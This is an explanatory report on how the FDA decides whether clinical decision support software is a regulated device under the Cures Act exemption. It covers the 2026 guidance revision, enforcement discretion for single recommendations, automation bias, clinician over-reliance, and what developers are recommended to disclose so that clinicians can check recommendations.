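# Clinician over-reliance on AI decision support under FDA regulation

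## How the FDA decides which clinical software it regulates

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's illness. The term covers very different tools. One kind, built into electronic health records, alerts a doctor when a newly prescribed drug interacts with one the patient already takes. Another calculates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test result. A third analyses CT scans or mammograms and marks spots that could be tumours.

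The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that oversees drugs and medical devices, regulates the image reader as a medical device but not the interaction alert. It could regulate the risk calculator, but has announced that it does not intend to. These outcomes depend on several tests, including whether the clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other licensed professional) can check the software's advice rather than simply follow it. How often clinicians follow advice they should have rejected therefore matters legally as well as for patients.

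### Devices, risk classes and routes to market

FDA's authority over software starts from the definition of a medical device in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* describes a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or function by non-chemical means. Software can meet this definition without being part of any hardware.

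Whether FDA regulates a piece of software as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online questionnaire for software developers, defines intended use as the general purpose of a product, meaning the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. FDA can find that intent in what the company writes about the product, in its design, or in how the company distributes it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's guidance for makers of these tools, gives the example of software that analyses an image of the retina to let a person into a secure building, which is not a device. Software that analysed the same image for signs of eye disease would be one. How a particular doctor uses the product largely does not affect its legal status.

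The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control it considers necessary for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, class I devices carry the lowest risk and need only "general controls", the baseline duties that apply to every device. Class II devices also need "special controls", requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III devices, such as those that sustain life, carry the highest risk and also need premarket approval.

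Three main routes lead to the market:

- **510(k) clearance.** The company notifies FDA and shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Most class II devices take this route.
- **De Novo classification.** This route serves a new kind of device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. Once FDA has classified such a device, FDA lets later products use it as the predicate for their own 510(k)s.
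- **Premarket approval.** Most class III devices need it, and it is the most demanding of the three.

Most class I devices and some class II devices need no FDA review before sale, but their makers still have other duties. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* lists labeling the product properly, registering the business and listing the device with FDA, and following good manufacturing practice. A developer whose software falls outside the definition of a device has none of these duties and does not need premarket review.

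### The Cures Act exemption

In December 2016 the U.S. Congress, in the *21st Century Cures Act*, took five kinds of software out of the device definition. Four of them are fairly uncontroversial: programs for hospital administration, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, and programs that store or display laboratory results without interpreting them. Decision support is the fifth. The provision is section 3060 of the Cures Act, which added a new section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the clause on decision support is 520(o)(1)(E). FDA divides that clause into four criteria. In plain words:

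1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. FDA reads this as ruling out software that replaces or directs the professional's judgment.
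4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software in deciding about an individual patient.

FDA classifies software that meets all four criteria as Non-Device CDS. Decision support software that fails any one of them and otherwise fits the device definition is Device CDS.

Criteria 1 and 2 depend on the data that software analyses. A single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, which software can analyse without being a device, whereas readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, and gives examples instead of a numerical cutoff. Software that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration is a device, but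 software that takes the average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease and lists follow-up options can be exempt. In radiology, the radiologist's written report is medical information and the scan is an image, so software can analyse the report and stay exempt but cannot do so if it analyses the scan. Even an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

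Whether the FDA regulates a piece of clinical software has little to do with how easily a clinician can check its result, which only Criterion 4 addresses directly. A radiologist can at least look at the spot that an image reader has marked, while a family doctor may have no practical way to recompute a statistical risk estimate. The image reader is still a device because of Criterion 1.

The exemption covers only software for health care professionals. In its current guidance, FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. For example, a program that helps a person with diabetes work out an insulin dose fails Criterion 3 because its user is not a health care professional. FDA may not actively police every symptom checker, however, since some of its other policies on software for the public are lenient.

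Congress also applied the exemption to individual software functions, not whole products. One hospital software system may contain both a drug-interaction alert, which is exempt, and an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), which is a device. FDA cannot regulate the alert, but when it reviews the alarm, it may consider how the alert affects the alarm.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes FDA, may return an exempt decision-support function to device status on finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must first publish a proposed order with the supporting evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment. In making the finding, the Secretary must consider, among other factors, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation.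 Software that meets the statutory test for class III also remains a device, even if it meets the four criteria for exemption.

### Non-device, device, and enforcement discretion

The statute determines two of the three possible outcomes. Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, and FDA has no authority to regulate it as one. The drug-interaction alert is not a device if it draws on sources such as approved drug labelling and lets the clinician see them. Software that has a medical purpose but fails to meet any one of the criteria is a device. This includes the image reader and the sepsis alarm, even though the alarm may use only information from the patient's record.

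FDA itself added the third outcome, "enforcement discretion," in which it says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on a product that may legally be a device. The Cures Act expressly preserves that power. FDA's 2026 guidance applies it to software that gives the clinician one recommendation instead of a list of options, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The agency's example is the cardiovascular risk calculator, but a calculator would remain a device under FDA's active oversight if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours or also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction.

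Neither enforcement discretion nor exemption requires a developer to make a submission to FDA, but enforcement discretion is less secure. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary on the FDA Law Blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) wondered why the agency had not widened its reading of Criterion 3 instead, and observed that its choice leaves it free to withdraw the leniency later. Withdrawing an exemption that Congress granted would require the formal order described above or a new statute. The policy's scope is also unclear in places. The law firm Covington noted that FDA does not explain how a developer should judge whether only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

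### How the guidance changed between 2017 and 2026

Congress did not define terms such as "independently review" and "rely primarily", and FDA has explained how it interprets them in guidance. Unlike the statute, the guidance does not bind developers or the agency. FDA describes it as current thinking, uses "should" for recommendations rather than requirements, and allows developers to take another approach that satisfies the law. Developers still pay close attention to the guidance because they can use it to judge which products FDA is likely to pursue.

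FDA published a first draft of the guidance in 2017 and a revised draft in 2019. It issued the final version on 28 September 2022, which was markedly stricter than many developers had expected. According to Covington, the drafts had proposed enforcement discretion for some software aimed at patients, but the final version dropped this. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery reported at the time that FDA now held that software failed Criterion 3 if it gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease, and that FDA favoured lists of options over single answers. The firm expected FDA oversight to cover many products that their makers had treated as exempt.

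On 6 January 2026 FDA replaced that document without inviting public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger called unusual for changes of this size. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in artificial intelligence, although the text does not mention AI as a policy subject. FDA removed the statement on risk scores, added the enforcement discretion for single recommendations, and moved its treatment of urgent decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. On 29 January it reissued the guidance to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, which it called a minor correction. FDA's website lists the January 2026 text as final.

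Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Gonzalez and Newberger thought FDA was reading the exemption more broadly and asked whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington saw no fundamental shift toward deregulation, since the agency had kept most of its policies and its basic interpretation of the statute. Both descriptions fit the text, but Gonzalez and Newberger's better describes the practical effect on hospitals, because a risk score that FDA's 2022 guidance treated as a regulated device can now, within limits, reach clinicians without FDA review.

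### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

FDA gives a psychological reason for caring whether a clinician can check the software. Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to an automated suggestion. Imagine a radiologist who would have called a spot on a mammogram harmless, and who knows that the software marks many harmless spots, but who orders a biopsy chiefly because the software marked this one. FDA distinguishes two kinds of mistake that the bias can produce:

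- An **error of commission** is acting on wrong automated advice. A program recommends an antibiotic because the patient's allergy appears only in a scanned letter that it cannot read, and the doctor prescribes the drug.
- An **error of omission** is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A doctor prescribes a beta-blocker that is dangerous in asthma and does not ask about asthma, because the record system usually raises an alert and this time shows none.

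The agency adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet Criterion 4.

A clinician over-relies on a tool when they follow it in a particular case where their own judgment or other available evidence would have been better. Suppose a risk calculator returns a low figure for a man whose father and brother both died of heart attacks in their forties. The calculator has no field for family history. His doctor knows the history and would normally have treated him, but over-relies on the calculator and doesn't. Following a wrong figure that nobody could have recognised as wrong might have led to an equally bad result, but it would not have been over-reliance.

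Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting a tool's advice when the tool is right and the clinician is wrong. For example, image-reading software correctly marks a small bleed on a head scan, but an emergency doctor who has seen a dozen false marks that week dismisses it. The two failures have to be counted together, because a clinician who ignored every recommendation would never over-rely on the software but would lose any benefit it offered.

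Over-reliance matters legally because Criterion 4 in effect substitutes the clinician's check for FDA review. FDA reviews evidence about a regulated device that needs clearance or approval before it reaches patients. FDA does not do this for exempt tools. The developer judges whether the software meets the four criteria, and can ask FDA for a formal determination but doesn't have to. The clinician is then supposed to protect patients from a wrong recommendation by examining its basis and overruling it. The same holds for the tools under FDA's new enforcement discretion, because they too must meet Criterion 4.

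Congress framed the independent-review requirement in terms of the software's purpose. A developer must build a tool that lets clinicians review its recommendations independently, and must not intend them to rely primarily on its output. FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their tool allows this review, but neither the statute nor the guidance makes the exemption depend on how often clinicians actually check the output.

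## Supporting a decision and making one

Criterion 3 separates software that supports a clinician's decision from software that makes it. Congress did not define what goes beyond support, so FDA supplied its own test. Software meets Criterion 3 if it offers information and options that "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision. It fails if its maker intends it to replace or direct the clinician's judgment, or if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

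FDA mostly applies this test by looking at the form of the output. A program that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and returns a ranked list of treatments meets Criterion 3, but one that returned a single treatment would not. FDA is not completely consistent, though. Its examples of acceptable software include an alert that tells a doctor a test order duplicates an earlier one and gives only one recommendation, to cancel it.

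### Single answers in 2022 and 2026

In 2022 FDA justified its preference for lists by pointing to automation bias. It argued that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information than a clinician who sees several options. It therefore held that software failed Criterion 3 if it gave a specific course of treatment, a treatment plan for a particular patient or a specific instruction for follow-up. Software also failed if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one. A calculator that puts a patient's ten-year risk of stroke at 12 per cent does not recommend what to do about it, but it failed the same criterion as software that chooses the drug.

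Developers and some politicians objected. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought FDA had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The law firm Frier Levitt reports another complaint, that developers had to build "artificial choice" into their tools. If practice guidelines supported only one drug for a patient, a developer had to list others beside it to stay exempt.

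The critics had a good argument from the text. The clause does not mention the number of options, and a single recommendation is still a recommendation in ordinary English. FDA's worry about uncritical acceptance may be justified, but Congress dealt with reliance separately, in Criterion 4.

FDA's 2026 revision partly addressed the critics' objections. The agency deleted the passage on risk scores and moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4, leaving out the claim that single answers make the bias more likely. It kept the rule that a specific output fails Criterion 3, but no longer gives its original reason for the rule. It also softened the rule's effect through enforcement discretion for cases in which only one option is clinically appropriate.

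### Why the new policy is not an exemption

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) told clients that, under the new policy, software with a single recommendation "can be considered non-device CDS". FDA contradicted this two months later at a public briefing on 11 March. According to the transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that software with a specific output or directive "fails criterion three" but is still covered by the enforcement discretion policy. When asked whether a single risk score made a product a non-device or a device under enforcement discretion, an official said the latter.

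If FDA had found that software giving a single answer satisfies Criterion 3, such software would have fallen outside its authority when it also met the other criteria. Under enforcement discretion, the software is still a device and its maker still has a device maker's legal duties, but FDA does not intend to enforce them.

FDA has not explained why it chose enforcement discretion over a new reading of Criterion 3, but discretion let it require that only one option be clinically appropriate, a condition that would be hard to find in the statute. A new reading that allowed single recommendations would probably have allowed them in every case, including when a program picks one of four reasonable cancer drugs and hides the other three. Under the discretion policy, that program remains subject to active oversight because more than one option is clinically appropriate.

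Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". FDA comes closest in an example where software may present a single diagnosis because the alternatives are "highly improbable". FDA's other examples are looser. In one, a program recommends a specific antibiotic, although doctors can often choose among several. A developer who took the written condition literally would have to show that no other option was acceptable for the patient. At its briefing, however, FDA said the policy applies to risk scores where giving a single score is clinically appropriate. Most risk calculators would pass that test, since a calculator normally produces one number. FDA's examples favour the looser reading, but developers who rely on them depend on a policy the agency has never spelled out.

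### What moves a tool across the line

FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of programs. The first in each pair is a program FDA intends to leave alone, and the second is the same program with a changed feature, which FDA would actively regulate. At the March briefing, FDA officials named the criterion that each altered version fails.

The cardiovascular risk calculator loses FDA's leniency if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because it then serves an urgent decision and fails Criterion 4. The 24 hours are not a fixed limit, since FDA said some software that warns of harm within a day could still pass. FDA also hasn't given a period that is always long enough. It would leave alone a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It treats software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily heart rate and blood pressure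 readings as a device that supports urgent decisions, but doesn't state how far ahead that software looks. Gonzalez and Newberger also found the permitted time frame unclear. The developer of a program that predicts events over the coming week therefore has little guidance.

FDA would leave alone a program that recommends a particular approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. If the program also analyses spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose a bacterial infection, it fails Criterion 1 because it analyses a signal. The doctor may see the same single drug name on the screen in both cases.

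A program that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, falls under the discretion policy. A program that does the same for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency fails Criterion 4 because the patient may need treatment immediately, so the policy does not cover it.

The altered program in each pair directs the clinician no more forcefully than the original. Both versions fail Criterion 3 because both give one specific output, but FDA regulates only the version that also uses the wrong kind of data or serves an urgent decision. Criterion 3 therefore no longer determines whether FDA regulates software that offers a single appropriate answer.

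Another pair of examples shows that FDA still considers whether a program directs a clinician. It would leave unregulated a program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, even if the program sometimes suggests only one. It would regulate a program that establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or other signals. At the briefing, officials said this was because the program fails Criterion 1 and because it directs the clinician's judgment instead of recommending a diagnosis. But FDA does not explain how to tell a firm recommendation from a direction when both give a single diagnosis. Many of its favourable examples include a phrase such as "for an HCP [health care professional] to consider", or a statement that a clinician should review, revise and finalise the output.

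Having a clinician review the output does not by itself satisfy Criterion 3. FDA describes software that uses scans to create an individual radiotherapy plan for a clinician to review. FDA still classes the plan as a specific treatment directive, and the software also fails Criterion 1.

Software can also be a device and still only support a decision, although discussions of the exemption often treat being a device and making a decision as the same thing. FDA gives the example of a program that examines an abnormality on an image and returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The program fails Criteria 1 and 2 because of the image, but FDA raises no objection under Criterion 3.

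### Three senses of deciding

Disputes over whether software "makes" a decision are often confused because deciding can mean at least three things:

- **Legal authority.** The decider is the person whom the law and the hospital's rules entrust with the decision. For a prescription, this is the licensed prescriber.
- **The last act.** The decider is whoever, or whatever, takes the step that puts the decision into effect, such as signing an order or sending a referral.
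- **Control of the outcome.** The decider is the one whose assessment settles what happens to the patient. To test for this, imagine that the software had given a different and worse answer about the same patient. If the treatment would have changed with the answer, the software's assessment settled the outcome. If the clinician would have noticed and overruled it, the clinician's did.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues that a single label for how autonomous a health care robot is can hide who sets its goals, who approves risky actions, who can override it and who remains accountable.

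FDA's concern about replacing a clinician's judgment is about who controls the outcome. A maker's documents, however, mostly show who has legal authority and who takes the final step. Three cases show how far having that authority or taking that step can differ from controlling the outcome.

Suppose a program proposes a medication change for each of 200 patients, and a doctor signs all 200 orders. She has the legal authority and gives final approval each time, but we can't tell from her signatures whether she controls the outcome. If all 200 suggestions were right, and she examined each one and would have refused a bad one, then she made the decisions. If ten of them conflicted with something in the patient's record and she signed those too, then the program decided the treatment for at least those ten patients. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance on its own.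 Stronger evidence comes from cases in which the software was wrong and the clinician could have found out.

Suppose a program offers a ranked list and the clinician always takes the first item. FDA accepts ranked lists under Criterion 3, and the clinician formally chooses among the options. But the effect on patients is the same as if the program showed only the first item, and a program that did that would fail Criterion 3. Even a clinician who considers the whole list can choose only from the options the program included. One of FDA's examples of an acceptable list comes from a program that identifies which class of allergy drug is likely to help a patient most, then lists the available drugs in that class for the clinician to choose from.

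A clinician can also keep control of the decision when given a single recommendation, by reading it sceptically and rejecting it when it does not fit the patient. The number of options on the screen is therefore only a rough guide to who decides. It may still be useful, because a list reminds the clinician of alternatives and lets them compare them. FDA's 2022 argument was about what clinicians are likely to do, and it could be right on average but wrong about many individual clinicians.

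The last case is a triage tool that examines head scans as they arrive and moves those with a suspected bleed to the top of a radiologist's reading queue. The radiologist still reads every scan and writes every report. For the diagnosis, the radiologist has the legal authority, performs the last act and can control the outcome. The order of reading is a separate decision, in which the software performs the last act and controls the outcome because nobody approves each move. A patient whose bleed the software misses may wait behind patients with less urgent problems, and a false alarm can make other patients wait longer. The hospital or department that installed the tool has the legal authority over the order, and exercised it once for all patients.

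*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of registered trials of medical AI, reflects this difference in its scale of autonomy. It ranks triage tools that re-route patients or cases one level above tools that deliver a recommendation, score or alert. A clinician who receives a recommendation still decides whether to act on it, whereas re-routing can go ahead without a clinician having the chance to override it in each case. The higher ranking seems right for the order in which cases are read, but it would be misleading as a description of who makes the diagnosis, since a clinician still does that.

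US law covers the radiology triage tool on different grounds. The tool is a device because it analyses images, and FDA has a separate product code for "radiological computer-aided triage and notification software", according to AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*. It is less certain whether tools that set priorities from written records alone are devices. FDA noted at its briefing that the Cures Act does not expressly exempt software that prioritises patient information. Such software has to meet the four criteria like any other.

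### Devices that give the result themselves

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, goes further than any of these tools. It analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 FDA authorised it through the De Novo route to give a result without a specialist reading the photographs. A primary care practice can therefore screen its own patients and use the result to decide whom to refer to an eye specialist, who makes the full diagnosis and manages any treatment.

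The family doctor still has legal authority over the patient's care and makes the referral. But the practice does not need anyone who can interpret the photographs, so the software determines whether the screening result is positive. Most family doctors cannot check the result against the photograph, and the FDA authorised IDx-DR on the understanding that they would not have to. The patient's safety depends mainly on the software's accuracy. A missed case delays treatment, while a false positive sends a healthy patient to a specialist.

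Over-reliance is still possible with such a device. If a patient with a negative result reports sudden vision loss, the doctor has evidence that the software did not consider. Declining to refer that patient because of the negative result would be over-reliance, even though FDA intended doctors to rely on the same result for patients without symptoms.

*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* classifies IDx-DR as fully automated and criticises the division of software into assisting and autonomous. It proposes grades of autonomy that depend on who monitors the patient and responds to problems, whether there is a fallback, and where the hospital or practice uses the software. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), FDA also described regulated AI-enabled devices as spanning "a continuum of decision-making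 roles". For generative AI, it has proposed a scale from informational to action-taking, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. But developers still need to know whether their software meets Criterion 3, which has no intermediate grades.

Researchers have tried to count how many authorised devices fall at each point along such a scale. A survey published in 2021 covered 49 machine-learning devices that FDA had authorised by February 2020. Its authors read the FDA documents for each device and asked how the device and the clinician divided the task between them:

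- 23 devices were assistive, meaning that the clinician had to confirm or approve what the device provided.
- 12 supplied information on their own, such as a measurement of how well the heart pumps, which the clinician could then use in reaching a decision.
- 14 supplied a decision that somebody could act on directly. Most of these were triage tools, and IDx-DR was among them.

The survey also recorded which stage of the clinician's work each device automated. Twenty-nine of the 49 selected a decision, for example by reporting that a disease was present, so this group must include many of the assistive devices. Six devices reported whether a patient's case as a whole showed a disease. The researchers classed five of them as assistive because the makers had stated that the clinician was responsible for the final decision or should not rely on the device alone. The sixth, IDx-DR, produced the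 same general kind of output but was classed differently because the documents gave the clinician a different role.

*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* extends the earlier research to 104 devices that FDA authorised between May 2021 and April 2023. It classes 52 per cent of them as assistive, compared with 47 per cent in the first survey, and 99 of the 104 used imaging data. Both surveys are now out of date, as FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 entries by its update of 4 September 2026, according to the technology firm IntuitionLabs. Such counts also describe the use that makers intended, so they cannot show how often clinicians confirmed an assistive device's output in practice.

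The codes that American doctors use for billing depend instead on how the machine's work compares with the physician's. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* sorts services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous on this basis. A service is assistive only if the physician still has to do the analysis and interpretation, and has no less work than before. By that standard, a statement in the manual that the clinician is responsible would not make a device assistive if the device had already interpreted the image.

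### Intended use and actual use

These examples raise a general objection to the law, which classifies a tool largely by what its maker intends, even though whether it replaces a clinician's judgment depends on what the clinician does with it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds the same problem in Europe, where the rules use the software's purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving one, although its practical influence depends on behaviour. The two systems can classify the same tool differently. The EU's highest court has confirmed that software checking a patient's prescriptions for dangerous interactions or excessive doses may be a medical device, whereas in the United States an interaction alert can be exempt. But the European court, too, treated intended purpose as decisive.

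Suppose two hospitals buy the same risk calculator. At the first, doctors consider the score alongside other factors and often depart from it. At the second, managers have told staff to refer every patient above a certain score, and hardly anyone looks at the rest of the record. The calculator supports decisions at the first hospital and in effect makes them at the second, but its status under FDA law is the same. *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application*, which deals with medicine for older people, warns that because the line between recommending a decision and driving it blurs so easily, clinicians can come to rely heavily on tools that never needed formal approval.

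The usual reply is that a regulator needs a test it can apply before a product goes on sale, when there is no use to observe. Clinicians' habits also differ between hospitals and change over time. If legal status followed those habits, the same calculator would be a device in some hospitals and not in others, and its maker could gain new legal duties because a customer's staff had become less careful. FDA also does not regulate the practice of medicine, so it could not simply order the second hospital to change its referral rule.

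This reply convincingly defends intended use as the test for classifying a product, but it does not justify relying on the maker's own description of that use. FDA can also infer intent from a product's design, which can be inspected before sale. A screen that offers a large "accept" button and hides the reasons behind several menus is some evidence of the role the maker expects the clinician to play. A developer can also have clinicians try the software before sale on invented cases in which some recommendations are wrong, and record how often they notice the errors. FDA said at its briefing that it may ask for information on usability testing when it doubts that a product meets Criterion 4, but it has no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would resolve that doubt.

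Problems with exempt software are hard to detect after it is sold. The Secretary of Health and Human Services needs evidence of likely serious harm to return the software to device status, but device law does not require its makers to collect evidence on how clinicians use it. A hospital where doctors approve every recommendation may also have no reason to suspect a problem.

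## What it means for a clinician to check a recommendation

Criterion 4 depends on three undefined phrases: "independently review", "the basis" and "rely primarily". Each has a stricter and a looser reading, and FDA has mostly chosen the looser one.

FDA says a recommendation should rest on "information whose meaning could be expected to be independently understood" by the intended user. Clinicians must be able to understand the material without help, but all of it can come from the developer. To "independently review" a recommendation in this sense, they don't have to test it against evidence from outside the software. A cardiologist who reads a company's summary of its own validation study (a test of the software on cases with known outcomes) is reviewing the basis for a recommendation in FDA's sense, even if nobody outside the company has confirmed the results.

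"The basis" could mean the reasons for one recommendation about one patient, or the evidence that the software's recommendations are usually good. Congress wrote of the basis for the recommendations, which suggests the reasons. FDA includes both the way the software applied its logic to the patient and the development and validation of the algorithm. A developer can therefore supply much of the basis for every patient in a single manual.

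"Rely primarily" permits some reliance. FDA contrasts it with clinicians relying on "their own judgment" but does not say how much weight a recommendation may carry. One sensible test is whether the clinician would still have adequate grounds for the decision without the recommendation. A doctor who already suspected heart failure when the software suggested it would pass, but one who had no view until then would not. The test is awkward because clinicians are most likely to fail it when the software helps most, which is when they would not have found the answer themselves.

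### Three kinds of check

A clinician can check a recommendation in at least three ways, which need different information and catch different errors. Take a program that lists blood pressure drugs for a 70-year-old man:

- **Whether the tool works in general.** His doctor reads how well the program performed in tests, and on what kinds of patient.
- **Whether its reasoning fits this patient.** She looks at the facts the program used and how it got from them to the list. She may find that it had no recent kidney test, or that it ignored his history of falls.
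- **Whether the answer is right when she works it out afresh.** She puts the list aside, goes through the record and the practice guidelines, chooses a drug and compares.

The program's test results don't show which patients it is wrong about. If its lists are right for 95 patients in 100, the doctor knows that about five are bad, but not whether this is one of them. Examining the reasoning will reveal a bad list when the fault is visible, as with the missing kidney test, but not when the inputs all look correct and the fault is in the calculation. Working out the answer herself can catch that kind of fault too, but it usually takes longest and only helps if she is competent to answer the question. If her answer differs from the program's, she still has to find out which is wrong.

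Congress did not say which of these checks a clinician must be able to make. FDA's disclosure recommendations mostly help clinicians judge the tool in general and whether it suits the patient.

### What FDA recommends that developers disclose

FDA groups its recommendations under four headings.

The developer should state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. A clinician can then notice, without knowing how the software works, that a tool meant for adult patients is giving advice about a 15-year-old.

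The developer should identify the medical information that the software requires and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality it must have. A nurse who knows that a program requires a resting blood pressure can discount a result based on a reading taken just after the patient climbed the stairs. The list of inputs also helps a clinician who wants to reach an answer independently, because it shows which facts the developer considered relevant and which the program does not use.

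**Method, data and validation.** The developer should describe how it built and tested the algorithm. FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data represent their patients and whether the developer validated the software on cases it had not used to build it. They should also learn of any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. This information mainly helps a clinician judge whether the software works in general, but it also helps her judge whether it suits a particular patient if that patient belongs to a group that hardly appears in the data. It helps her work out the answer herself only if the software draws on something she can apply, such as a published guideline.

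Alongside the recommendation, the software should show relevant facts about the individual patient and any unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. This is the only group of disclosures that changes from one patient to the next, so it most directly helps clinicians judge whether the recommendation fits the patient.

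FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. This is sensible for a busy clinic, but the detail that would reveal a problem may then be on a screen that few clinicians open.

The 2026 revision softened FDA's recommendation on describing the software's methods. The 2022 text, transcribed in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) by the consultancy Innolitics, called for a summary of the logic or methods behind the recommendations. FDA now recommends "a summary of the general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user and the setting, and says this "could include" the logic or methods. A developer could read this as permission to describe its product as a machine-learning model built from hospital records and leave out how the model weighs the facts. But the change may matter less than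 the new wording suggests, because FDA kept its recommendations on patient-specific information and still faults software that gives clinicians no idea which facts influenced the result.

FDA also states that developers should describe the basis for a recommendation "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". In every case it expects "adequate background information about underlying sources in plain language", but a developer could provide that without revealing how the software calculates its answer.

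### A tool that passes and a tool that fails

Two of FDA's examples show how much depends on disclosure. One program lists treatments for end-stage kidney failure, and the other uses a woman's medical record and the radiologist's written report to list follow-up options after her annual mammogram. Neither program analyses images or supports an urgent decision. In both cases, FDA assumes that the clinician has enough time and training to assess the sources.

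| | Kidney-failure treatment list | Mammography follow-up list |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the recommendations | Published practice guidelines | An algorithm developed from 100,000 cases at 10 clinical sites |
| Purpose, user and patients | Clear | Clear |
| Inputs | Clear, with data quality requirements | Inadequate disclosure |
| Method, data and validation | Plain-language description, plus the guidelines and information on the studies behind them | Summary of performance, without details of how the development and validation data differ |
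| Individual patient | How the patient matches the guideline criteria, and whether any expected input is missing | Nothing on the key variables behind the recommendation |
| Result under Criterion 4 | Passes | Fails, so the software is a device |

A kidney specialist could check the treatment list in all three ways. She could read the evidence behind the guidelines, find which of their criteria her patient met, and apply the guidelines herself to see whether she gets the same options.

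The doctor using the mammography tool knows that it learned from a large number of cases, but not whether they resemble her patient. Most of the 100,000 might have come from two of the ten sites. Few of the women might have had dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Good average performance would then be weak evidence about a patient with dense breasts. To correct the faults that FDA identifies, the developer would have to:

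- list what the software takes from the medical record and from the radiologist's report;
- explain whether it validated the software on separate cases, and how the cases divide by site, breast density, ethnicity and other important factors;
- show the key variables that influenced each recommendation.

FDA reaches its conclusion from these omissions "taken together", so a developer that corrected only two of them could not be sure of passing.

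Even with full disclosure, the doctor could not reproduce the software's answer from the data. She might see that dense tissue and a family history of cancer led it to suggest an ultrasound, and judge whether that made sense. She could also decide on the follow-up herself from guidelines and experience, but she could do that without any disclosure. FDA apparently does not require that a clinician be able to repeat the software's calculation.

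Another pair of FDA's examples supports this interpretation. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy program passes because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study (such as its size and whether it was randomised) and points out the studies that best match the patient. The depression program fails because it does not make the full reports available or identify the closest matches. The two programs use much the same method, so a developer can gain or lose the exemption through disclosure alone.

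The favourable result for the chemotherapy program also depends on FDA's assumption that oncologists have the time and training to check its recommendations. An oncologist surely has the training to assess a clinical trial, but she may not have time during a clinic to read the reports behind a ranked list, and FDA offers no evidence that she would.

### Why urgent uses fail

FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, however much the developer discloses, because it considers the clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Even if the developer of a sepsis alarm published its data, its validation studies and the variables behind every alert, a nurse with a deteriorating patient could not read them before acting.

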